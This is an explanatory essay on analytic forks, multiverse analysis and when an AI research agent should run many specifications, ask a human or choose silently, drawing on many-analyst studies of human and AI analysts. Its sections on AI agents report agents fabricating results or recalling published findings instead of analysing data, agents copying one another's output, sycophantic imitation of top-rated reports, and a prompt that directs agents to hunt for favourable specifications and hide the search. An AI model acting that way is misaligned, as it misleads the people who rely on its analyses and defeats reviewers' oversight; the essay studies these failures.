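# When an AI research agent should run many analyses and report the spread instead of asking a human to choose

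## Analytic forks and the three ways an agent can handle them

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans, codes and runs a data analysis and writes up the result with little supervision. Like a human analyst, it often has to choose among several defensible ways to decide which cases to keep, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for. Statisticians have long known that these choices can change an answer, and over the past decade or so they have built methods for running many versions of one analysis and reporting how far the answers differ. An agent can easily run such methods. It can also ask the person it works for to choose, or pick one option itself and carry on.

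A football dataset shows what the choices look like. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked whether referees give more red cards (which send a player off) to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. They had records on 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and on the 3,147 referees those men had met during their careers, laid out as 146,028 player–referee pairs. Two raters scored skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. The question fits in a sentence, but anyone who wants to answer it has to settle at least these matters first:

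- Which players belong in the sample? The source had photographs for 1,586 of them. For most players the records cover several seasons and for newcomers only one, so an analyst might reasonably keep the newcomers or leave them out.
- Is the outcome the number of red cards in a player–referee pair, or just whether there was one?
- What should happen to outliers, the few extreme observations that can drag an estimate on their own? One team found that five of them strongly influenced its result. Other teams then checked their own results and found no such influence.
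- Which control variables should the analysis hold constant? The file had position, height, weight, age, club and league, among others.
- Should the model be linear, logistic (which works with the odds of a card) or Poisson (which works with counts)?
- How should the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, allow for the same players and referees turning up in many rows? Some teams clustered the errors, others built the grouping into the model, and five did nothing about it.

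Each of these is a fork, a point in an analysis with two or more options. A specification is one complete analysis, with one option taken at every fork. If the forks have *k*₁, *k*₂, … *k*ₙ options, there are *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ specifications, which grows fast as forks are added. For example, an analyst might allow two options each for the sample, the outcome and the outliers, plus four sets of control variables, three models and three treatments of the standard errors. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 specifications.

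Some combinations make little sense even when each option is fine alone. A Poisson model works well for counts but poorly for a yes-or-no outcome, and dropping that pairing removes 48 of the 288 specifications, leaving 240. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these methods, gives another example, in which an aggressive outlier rule and a complex model may each be defensible but produce unstable results together in a small sample. The number of specifications could also be much larger, because four sets of controls was a modest allowance. The football teams used fourteen optional control variables between them. Including or excluding each one gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets, which would raise the original 288 specifications to nearly 1.2 million, though nobody would defend all of them.

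The estimand is the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, including which effect, on which outcome, and for whom. Changing how standard errors are calculated doesn't change the estimand, but counting yellow cards (which were also in the file) instead of red ones does, because that is a different question about referees. Some forks are harder to classify. Holding position constant means comparing players who do the same job on the pitch, which could be a better answer to the original question or an answer to a new one, depending on what the person asking wanted to know.

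### Where the methods came from

Researchers worried about such modelling choices before the current terms for them existed. The economist Edward Leamer called them "whimsical" in 1983. In a 1985 paper he wrote, "A fragile inference is not worth taking seriously," which *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, uses as its epigraph.

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term multiverse analysis, which means running every combination of the defensible options and reporting all the results. Its example was a published pair of studies on whether women's fertility across the menstrual cycle affects their religiosity and political attitudes. In the first study, the original researchers found an effect on religiosity that depended on relationship status, with a p-value of 0.012. (A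 p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant.) Steegen and colleagues listed other ways of preparing the same data, many of them taken from the original researchers' earlier papers, and produced 120 versions of the dataset. Only seven gave a significant result. The published result was one of these seven and was not due to an arithmetic error.

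At about the same time, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the specification curve as a way to display such results (*Specification Curve*, working paper, 2015; final version, *Specification curve analysis*, 2020). The analyst first identifies the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The analyst then plots all their estimates in order of size, with the options behind each one shown beneath it, so that a reader can see, for example, whether all the low estimates share one set of control variables. Finally, the analyst tests the whole set of results jointly.

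Related terms include vibration of effects, multimodel analysis and manyverse analysis. Short and colleagues propose "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for any version that is systematic and transparent. A robustness report is a brief account, for a busy reader, of how far a conclusion changes under alternative analyses and which forks change it. In academic publishing, the term usually refers to reports by independent analysts. An agent can write one about its own work, with the drawback that it also chose the alternatives.

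### How much the forks matter when people do the analysis

All of this would be unnecessary if defensible analyses mostly agreed. In the football project, Silberzahn and colleagues tested whether they do by giving the data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts, who chose their methods independently. The teams then commented on one another's methods without seeing any results, and could revise their own before submitting a final analysis. Although this stage should have made their methods more similar, the teams still ended up with 21 different combinations of control variables.

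Their estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher at the darkest end of the skin-tone scale than at the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

The widely cited range somewhat overstates the disagreement, since 26 of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48. The largest, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval so wide (0.11 to 78.66) that the analysis established almost nothing. But even teams with the same estimate could reach different conclusions. Two teams estimated 1.28, but one found a significant effect (interval 1.04 to 1.57) and the other did not (0.77 to 2.13). Someone who had hired only one of these teams would not have known that the other reached a different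 conclusion.

Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the variation, and nor did their peers' ratings of quality. One fork did stand out, though only once people compared results. The leader of one team noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might account for some of the null findings. The file recorded club and league only at the time of data collection, and players move, so the teams argued over whether those controls belonged in the analysis at all. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used them to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep. (Critics have since disputed whether all 29 teams were even estimating the same quantity.)

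Organisers of such projects may also pick messy data on purpose. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by taking a stratified random sample of 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018, with one claim from each. At least five analysts per claim received the original paper and its data, and each tested the claim as they judged best and reported one main result. In total, 457 people produced 504 reanalyses.

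Of those reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed much less closely. The project converted results to Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation, and could compare 396 reanalyses with their originals. Only 34% came within 0.05 of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.20. The 0.20 band is wide, given that the median original effect was 0.43.

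Agreement looks weaker when counted by claim than by reanalysis. All reanalysts upheld the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalyses of a claim would agree about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). The actual figure is higher, which suggests that some claims survive nearly any reasonable analysis and others don't. The average rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to the particular dataset an agent is analyzing. Knowing the study design helps a little, since all reanalysts agreed with the original for 47% of the experimental claims and 27% of the observational ones, probably because an experiment leaves the analyst less to decide.

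These numbers could understate or overstate how much analysts disagree. The reanalysts had read the original paper, which may have anchored them to its methods, and the project had already excluded papers whose results it could not reproduce by following the original procedure. But some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, and some of the disagreement may come from weak analyses, though self-rated expertise made no visible difference. Five attempts also can't cover every reasonable way to analyze a dataset. Still, it seems safe to say that a single defensible analysis often gives only one of several possible answers, and that nobody can tell from that analysis alone whether the others agree with it.

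### Choosing silently, asking, or running everything

An agent that reaches a fork can choose an option without telling the human, who then receives one estimate and one confidence interval. That interval covers sampling error, the luck of which cases ended up in the data, but not how the estimate varies across the other 239 analyses. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes this as a problem of asymmetric information, because the analyst with the data can see how sensitive the result is and the reader can't. With an agent the problem can be worse, because the write-up could be identical whether the agent tried ten specifications and reported the most striking or took the first method that came up and never looked at another.

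Making the agent fix its whole plan before it sees any estimates would prevent cherry-picking, but it wouldn't make the chosen path any more justified than the alternatives. Aczel and colleagues make this point about preregistration, the equivalent rule for human researchers.

Escalation means stopping to ask a human to make a choice. The human then knows that the fork exists and decides it, which helps when the choice depends on what they want to find out. But the analysis still ends in one specification, and a person who answers before any estimates exist can't know whether the answer matters. For example, someone overseeing the football analysis might get two questions, one about outliers and one about controlling for club and league. Both sound like routine technicalities, so the human couldn't tell from the wording which one deserved more thought. Judging by the teams' results, the outliers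 mattered to one analysis and hardly at all to the others, while the controls may have decided whether some teams found an effect.

The third way is to run all the defensible options and report the spread. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The software behind *The Many Worlds of Analysis* estimates 1,000 specifications in seconds on an ordinary computer. The human then knows how much the estimates vary and which forks cause the variation. A fork is decisive if its options lead to different conclusions. If no fork is decisive, the human learns that the choices made no difference to the conclusion, which they could not have learned by choosing an option for the agent.

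The human doesn't learn which option was right, or anything about options the agent failed to think of. According to the same chapter, human researchers almost uniformly underestimate how many different models their colleagues would be willing to run. Agents working separately on one dataset also diverge, so there is little reason to trust a single agent's list of options by default.

The spread can also mislead, more subtly, by combining answers to different questions. Suppose an agent analyses the red cards with and without position held constant, and reports the range of estimates. Most readers will take that range as uncertainty about a single fact. Part of it may instead be the difference between two facts, one about all players and one about players in the same position, and the person who commissioned the work may care about only one of them. Running both analyses takes little compute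 and is informative, but it doesn't settle which question to answer.

Running every analysis can clearly replace asking a human in some cases, such as when the choice of outlier rule barely changes the estimate, but clearly can't in others. It is hard to tell when a report of many analyses makes asking unnecessary and when it hides a judgement that a human should have made.

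## What AI agents choose when nobody decides for them

In 2026, several research groups gave many agents the same data and question and compared the results. Their findings give little support to the idea that an agent's choices are typical of competent analysts, or that its training has taught it to find the best analysis. If either were true, a human would lose little by letting the agent choose silently.

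### Agents disagree with one another

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the red-card data from the football project and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to finish a task. The other was a survey of American voters that goes back to 1948, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In each run, the agent had up to an hour to clean the data, fit models, write a report and decide whether the data supported the hypothesis.

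Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each dataset so that the agents wouldn't disagree just because they were estimating different quantities. In the red-card dataset, every agent had to report the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The agents still reached different conclusions on all three datasets. In the voter survey, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many control variables to include and whether to pool the election years.

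Bad work might explain this disagreement. In early trials, some agents made up results, and others recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the file, so Bertran and colleagues had another agent audit every run. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read the whole transcript, including the code and its output, so it could check that the reported numbers came from the data. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. The runs that passed still disagreed, so bad work can't be the whole explanation, at least as far as an AI auditor can detect it.

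In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar test on financial data as the pilot for a system they built later. They modelled it on #fincap, a project in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on one dataset. Gao and Xiao used 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent received about 7 billion rows of data, covering every trade and best-quote update over ten years for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each worked in its own sealed container, because agents in trial runs without this precaution had found and copied one another's output. For each of six features of the market, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average change per year and test whether that change differed from zero. The whole pilot, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took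 about 25 hours.

The interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates. In the first round it varied a great deal between hypotheses:

| What the agents measured | Median estimate (% per year) | Interquartile range (% per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 |
| Quoted spread (the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell) | −6.21 | 0.43 |
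| Realised spread (what traders who supply those prices earn) | 4.75 | 5.28 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 |

The agents nearly agreed about the quoted spread and volatility, where it is fairly clear what to measure. But on four of the six hypotheses, the interquartile range of their estimates was more than three times the standard error that a typical agent reported.

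A small technical choice could reverse the answer. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. Autocorrelations can be negative, so an agent has to decide whether to track the signed value or only its size. If an autocorrelation drifts from −0.04 to −0.06, for example, the signed value falls but the size grows. In the pilot, agents that used the size found a median trend of +1.6% a year, and agents that used the signed value found −0.6%. Few people commissioning such an analysis would know to ask which one the agent used.

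### Each model has its own habits

The agents' choices differed systematically between the two models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation measures, while all fifty Opus agents instead used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over long and short intervals. On three of the hypotheses, 64% to 88% of the Opus agents worked with logarithms, against 4% to 31% of the Sonnet agents. The two models' results differed significantly on all six hypotheses.

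Both measures of efficiency are standard in finance, so neither model was making a mistake. But a user might pick Sonnet over Opus for its price or speed without knowing that the choice of model also tends to determine the measure of market efficiency. Repeating the analysis with the same model wouldn't reveal this. Someone who ran Opus fifty times would see every run use variance ratios, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that there was no choice of measure to make.

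Gao and Xiao also gave the first-round task to 35 agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Where the quantity to measure was clear, the two companies' agents agreed closely, with a median fall in the quoted spread of 6.2% a year for both. Elsewhere, the Codex agents split over many of the same choices, but in different proportions. Their estimates were closer together than the other agents' on every hypothesis, but not necessarily more accurate, because agents that share a habit will agree even if the habit is a bad one.

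How much the model matters seems to depend on the data. Bertran and colleagues found that different models given the same prompt could diverge substantially on the football and programming data but much less on the voter survey.

### What the agents leave out

Agents with strong habits may miss some options altogether. All 150 agents in the pilot estimated change over time by fitting a regression line, whereas 58% of the human teams in #fincap used relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao caution that their instructions may be partly responsible, because they asked agents to estimate an average change per year and test it against no change, which suggests fitting a line.

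*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) offers a better comparison because its agents and the human teams worked from the same instructions. The study used the original #fincap data, 720 million trades in futures on a European share index, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model never saw them. It received a description of the dataset and the material the human teams had received, and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own machines. If the code failed, the model got the error message and tried again.

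Most AI runs added a linear trend to a model, while the human teams split more evenly between that method and averaging relative or logarithmic changes. The wording of the instructions is therefore probably not the only reason for the gap in Gao and Xiao's pilot. The AI runs also almost never used daily data, which many human teams preferred. They rarely removed the opening and closing periods of the trading day, excluded the weeks in which contracts settle, or dealt with outliers, though a fair number of human teams did. A model that can't look at the data is less likely to notice outliers, so the difference in handling them may not hold for agents that can. Three other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) made similar choices.

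The AI runs' estimates had a narrower interquartile range than the human teams' on three of the six hypotheses, about the same range on one and a wider range on two. These raw estimates also reflect implementation details that a list of major forks would leave out. To isolate the effect of the major forks, Huang and colleagues matched every human and AI analysis to the closest path through a fixed list of options, then compared the estimates those paths produce. In this comparison, the AI range was narrower on all six hypotheses and zero on two of them.

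On the simpler hypotheses, the narrower AI range fell in roughly the same place as the human one. On market efficiency, though, the median AI path gave +3.5% a year and the median human path gave −4.8%. The differences were largely the same when Huang and colleagues kept only the human teams with the best credentials and work.

They call such departures from human practice "AI errors" but don't claim the humans were right, and they point out that some common human decisions arguably introduce bias. An agent that skips a dubious outlier rule may be doing better work than the people who apply it. A reader can't tell from agreement among many agents whether this has happened, because they'd agree in either case.

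### What an opinion in the prompt does

People who commission an analysis usually have some idea of what it will find, and they may put this in the prompt. Bertran and colleagues tested the effect by writing five versions of their prompt. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. A fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the defensible specification that most favoured the hypothesis. The fifth and most aggressive version repeated this instruction in capital letters, added that the user didn't care how the agent did it, and told the agent not to mention the search in its report.

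The share of runs that found support for the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive prompt and 23% under the neutral one. Among the runs that passed, the gap between prompts narrowed but did not disappear. Simply describing the hypothesis as true or false made only a modest difference.

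But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a much larger effect from belief alone. It started from a study in which human teams had used one international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Among the 42 teams with a clear stance on immigration, those in favour of it tended to find that it raises support, while those against it tended to find that it lowers support. On average, the two groups differed by 2.8 percentage points (0.028) in their estimates of how much support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point.

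Miao and colleagues gave the same survey to Claude Code agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and described each agent as a scientist with strong views. Half were told that immigration laws should be much tougher, and half that they should be much more relaxed. Both versions told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then picked one of the hundred as its finding. With 20 agents on each side, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. The gap in *z*-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) was much larger for the agents, at 5.7 compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Agents given opposing beliefs also reached diverging results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and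 body weight.

Because the agents logged every model they fitted, Miao and colleagues could see where the agents' beliefs affected their analyses. The two sides' estimates were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged over the next nine as each agent looked at its earlier results and decided what to try next. For example, two agents on opposite sides saw almost the same slightly negative result from a simple regression and responded in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent noted it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and decided to control for them.

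The agents tended to choose a final result that favoured their side more than the average model from their last round did. Miao and colleagues call this stage selection and the one before it exploration. Both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

They also repeated the immigration experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which left no real relationship to find. The two sides' results still differed by 0.008. Analytic choices alone can therefore turn a belief into a difference in results, although the gap was more than twice as large with the real data.

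Belief mattered much more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Miao and colleagues' prompt told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and had it look at a hundred results before choosing one to report. Bertran and colleagues' fixed estimand probably doesn't explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed the estimand too. If the prompt is the reason, an agent with a slant does most damage when it runs many analyses but reports few of them. If the agent had reported all hundred models, they would have made a decent start on a multiverse analysis.

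### Why more agents and a reviewer don't settle it

Having other agents check the work did little to reduce the spread of estimates in the pilot. In the second stage, one Sonnet agent and one Opus agent rated each report and criticised its methods, and the original agent then revised it. Many revisions were substantial, and 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. If there had been one best analysis and the reviewers could recognise it, the estimates should have moved closer together.

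Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports and asked for another revision. This time the agents converged, and the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99% among those that settled on the same kind of measure. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, which the top-rated reports used.

The results for trading volume suggest that the agents copied the reports rather than learned from them. The move to variance ratios alone could have been learning, since a good report might make a persuasive case for them. But 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, most would have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao saw no analytical reason for the swap and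 concluded that the agents were imitating the reports. They suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what seems to please people. The evidence for copying is fairly strong, but their explanation for it is a guess. The study used simple prompts and only one round of review, so a more carefully designed process might work better.

Reviewers also have trouble catching analyses biased by a belief. Miao and colleagues used an agent from a different company (Codex, running GPT-5.4) to check the final analyses for major methodological errors. It passed 137 of 160 (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing sides. They also asked three people with PhD-level training in statistics to judge each analysis in a sample of 40, without telling them that an AI had produced it. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

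These pass rates are probably a little too high. Another agent had already repaired faults in the statistical inference before the AI review, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. But even perfect reviewers would have struggled to tell whether the choice of analysis was biased, because each analysis can be sound on its own and they saw a summary of only one, with nothing about the other 99. Detecting that bias takes some knowledge of what else the agent could have reported, which is the idea behind the m-value, a statistic that Miao and colleagues propose.

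A reviewing agent is useful for removing invalid analyses, as Bertran and colleagues' auditor did with a third of the runs. But it can't choose among the remaining defensible analyses when the right choice depends on something the prompt doesn't contain. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written method of one of the human teams from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result, so at least for that analysis, the remaining choices mattered little once somebody had made the main ones.

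The same habits can affect an agent that runs every option it can think of. If it never considers averaging relative changes, its multiverse analysis will omit that option, and the spread may look narrower than it should. Newer models still seem to have this problem. In the pipeline that Gao and Xiao built after the pilot, runs with newer Claude models and with GPT-5.6 Sol still disagreed on about a third of the options that both had considered. Drawing options from several companies' models should help with habits specific to one company's models, but not with habits they all share. A human who knows the field might spot options that all the models missed, but only if the agent asks.

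## What asking a human costs and what the answer is worth

An agent that asked about every analytic choice in the football data would have had at least six questions before it fitted a model. Each question interrupts someone, who has to remember the project, work out what the question means and make a decision, while the agent may have to wait. The answer may save the agent from running an analysis that nobody wanted. Asking makes sense when the answer is worth more than the time and effort needed to get it, and decision theory has a standard way to work that out.

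### Putting a value on an answer

The value of information is the expected loss that someone avoids by learning a fact before acting. At a fork, the fact is which option the human would want. To find the net value of asking, take the expected loss from the agent's best guess, subtract the expected loss if it learns the answer first, and then subtract the cost of the question:

net value of asking = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *h*)] − E[minₐ *L*(*a*, *h*)] − *c*

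Here *L*(*a*, *h*) is the loss when the agent takes option *a* and the human wanted option *h*. E is the average over the options the human might want, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, and *c* is the cost of asking. The middle term is zero if taking the option the human wanted causes no loss.

This way of thinking about questions dates back to at least 1999, when a paper by Horvitz recommended it for deciding when software should act and when it should consult its user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites that paper and two from 2026 that apply the approach to clarifying questions.

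In an invented example, an agent has two options and estimates that the human is equally likely to want either. A wrong guess leads to 10 hours of rework, and asking takes 1 hour, counting both the human's time and the delay. Guessing leads to an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 hours of rework, so asking saves 4 hours. With these numbers, asking saves time on average whenever the agent's best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

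Now suppose both options give the same conclusion, and the human needs only the conclusion. Nobody has to redo anything after a wrong guess, so asking wastes 1 hour.

Before it runs anything, the agent can't tell which of these situations it is in. Suppose that 30% of forks like this one turn out to be decisive. Asking straight away then gains 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 hours on average, compared with guessing. But if running both options costs the equivalent of 0.1 hours, the agent can run both and ask only when the conclusions differ. That gains 0.3 × (5 − 1) − 0.1 = 1.1 hours, because it spares the human 70% of the questions. Running both first is the better plan whenever it costs less than the questions it saves, which will often be true of a few extra regressions. (This ignores the possibility that seeing the results will sway the human's answer.)

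The result is only as accurate as the agent's estimates, and the habits of current models are a reason to distrust those. An agent with a habit as strong as the Opus agents' preference for variance ratios might estimate a 95% chance that its usual option is right. It would then expect to lose half an hour by guessing, so it wouldn't ask. If the true chance were 50%, guessing would lose it 4 hours on average.

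The example also assumes somebody notices a wrong guess. If nobody does, the work isn't redone, and the human publishes or acts on an answer to the wrong question, which could do far more harm than losing 10 hours. An agent that learned only from complaints would therefore tend to underestimate the harm of guessing.

Finally, the formula leaves out the chance that the human is wrong. If the human picks the right option only 60% of the time, the expected loss after asking is 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5 hours, the same as guessing. If the human answers at random to get back to other work, asking is worse than guessing.

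### When one person oversees many agents

The cost of asking a question depends on what else the person has to do, so it isn't fixed at an hour. Wang and colleagues' paper is mainly about this problem. In their model, several agents share one human, and each agent needs one missing fact to finish its task. For example, an agent choosing a supplier may need to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which might appear in records of earlier orders.

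In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can either search the records or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact in each period. It can also send the human a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The human has a fixed probability of being available in each period and answers one question at a time. Every delay, search, interruption and answer carries a penalty. Wang and colleagues assume that answers and successful searches are always correct, and that the agents know all the probabilities.

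Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let *p* be the probability that it is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 14% after two failures and 4% after four.

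An agent with no other work left should follow a policy with two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. One tells it when to send the question. The other tells it when to stop searching while the question is waiting. If *w* is the cost of one period's delay, *a* the probability that the human is available, η the cost of an answer and *c* now the cost of a search, a waiting agent should keep searching as long as

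*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves, namely the human's time to answer and the expected wait. In Wang and colleagues' example, *w* and η are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so a waiting agent gives up after five failed searches. An agent that has not yet asked should ask at once if the cost of interrupting the human is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At the highest cost, the agent searches for longer than a waiting agent would because it can still avoid the interruption.

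One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off asking, but the opposite can be true. Take a case where the records contain the fact with probability 0.5, one search settles whether they do, an interruption costs 1 and the other costs are as before. The model gives these expected total costs:

| | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once, search if the human is away |
|---|---|---|
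| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking a human, because it would otherwise just wait. An agent with other work should ask at once, because it can work while the human answers, whereas searching would take time it needs for that work. Asking at once raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. The saving here is tiny, but the pattern seems to be common. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches and more work, an extra unit of work increased the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

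Each question also delays the other agents' questions. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that accounts for this by estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, including asking about everything. Most of that reduction came from balancing searches against questions for each task separately. Accounting for delays between tasks lowered the cost by only about another 1% in these small sets, but by 12% when 48 tasks shared one human.

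The model doesn't cover the 10-hour example, because its agents never act on a guess and redo the work later. But it does suggest that an agent planning to run both options anyway could send its question first, since those runs don't depend on the human's answer. The agent could then run both options while it waits and withdraw the question if the conclusions agree. This is better than running both options before asking if a delay would be worse than an unnecessary interruption.

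### What researchers say about silent choices

Agents that never ask also take up people's time. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs that last from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. They typically spent between half an hour and a few hours making sense of a finished run.

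One of them described points where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one without mentioning it. He called this "a matter of taste" and said agents don't have taste, so they need to tell him about such choices. Another saw an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. A third found by accident that an agent had set a sampling limit of 20 in an experiment that should have had 2,000.

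These experiences affected how much work people were willing to delegate. Every participant reported delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question, and less when they couldn't. The man who complained about taste had become reluctant to give agents long tasks after hidden decisions caused him trouble. A silent choice can therefore do harm beyond the project it was made in.

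The interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The participants were few, worked largely in AI and neuroscience, and spoke from memory to a team designing a tool for this problem. They also did not necessarily want agents to ask them more questions. An agent can report a choice without stopping to ask about it, and Suh and colleagues' tool takes that approach. It displays a run as a tree of the paths the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with reasons for those it ruled out. In a comparison with a standard chat workspace, 14 researchers reported understanding the agent's decisions better with the tool and finding the work less demanding.

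### How much protection approval gives

One interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, had an agent that sometimes laid out the possible decisions and its reasons. The neuroscientist reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time.

The rate at which the human followed the agent's recommendations could mean either that the agent gave good advice or that the human approved it without checking. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 follows the agent 80% of the time. So does someone who rejects one recommendation in five at random, but on average that person approves 16 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects 16 good ones. We can only tell these reviewers apart if we know which recommendations they rejected.

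If the neuroscientist was like the careful reviewer, the questions were probably worth asking. Using the times in the earlier example, a 20% chance of preventing 10 hours of rework saves 2 hours on average, or 1 hour after subtracting the time the question takes. But the 20% is one person's estimate of their own behaviour, and seeing a top recommendation may have influenced some of the choices.

Frequent questions may also make people less careful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. If so, asking trivial questions makes the human more likely to approve a bad choice later.

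Even careful approval covers only what the human sees. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an eye hospital's records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent wrote its own analysis plan from a clinical objective and then carried it out. All nine plans identified the right statistical framework, but the quality of a plan didn't predict whether the code was correct. Repeating a run didn't reliably expose the mistakes either, because the agent made identical errors in independent sessions.

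This was one dataset, with three runs per condition, but one of the Atlas interviewees had a similar experience. This person confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan, then found an implementation error that affected the result. A human who approves a method can prevent the agent from using the wrong one, but somebody still has to check the code.

### What a human knows that the data don't

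Some questions are worth asking even when they take a lot of a person's time, because no amount of computing could answer them. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, describes someone who asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The agent finds a pattern, but it depends on a handful of days with very few recorded steps. Those may have been quiet days, or the person may have taken off the watch that counts the steps. The agent can run the analysis with and without those days to see how much they matter. It can't tell from the step counts which version is right, but the person may be able to say immediately.

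Zhu recommends asking about things the user knows from experience. Most people without statistical training can't say whether their observations are independent, but they can say whether the same person might appear in the data twice. A doctor may not know what "conditional exchangeability" means but can explain how patients came to receive one treatment rather than another. Questions like these take less time to answer and are more likely to be answered correctly. The agent still has to work out what the answer implies for the analysis.

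The human also knows what the study is for, which often determines the quantity to estimate. A league checking its referees for bias might want position held constant, while a players' union asking how often its dark-skinned members get sent off might not. The purpose also affects whether a fork is decisive. A change in the odds ratio from 1.1 to 1.3 might not matter for a newspaper article but might matter a lot to a league with a fixed threshold for retraining referees. Without knowing the purpose, an agent can calculate how far two estimates differ but can't choose a sensible value for *L* in the formula.

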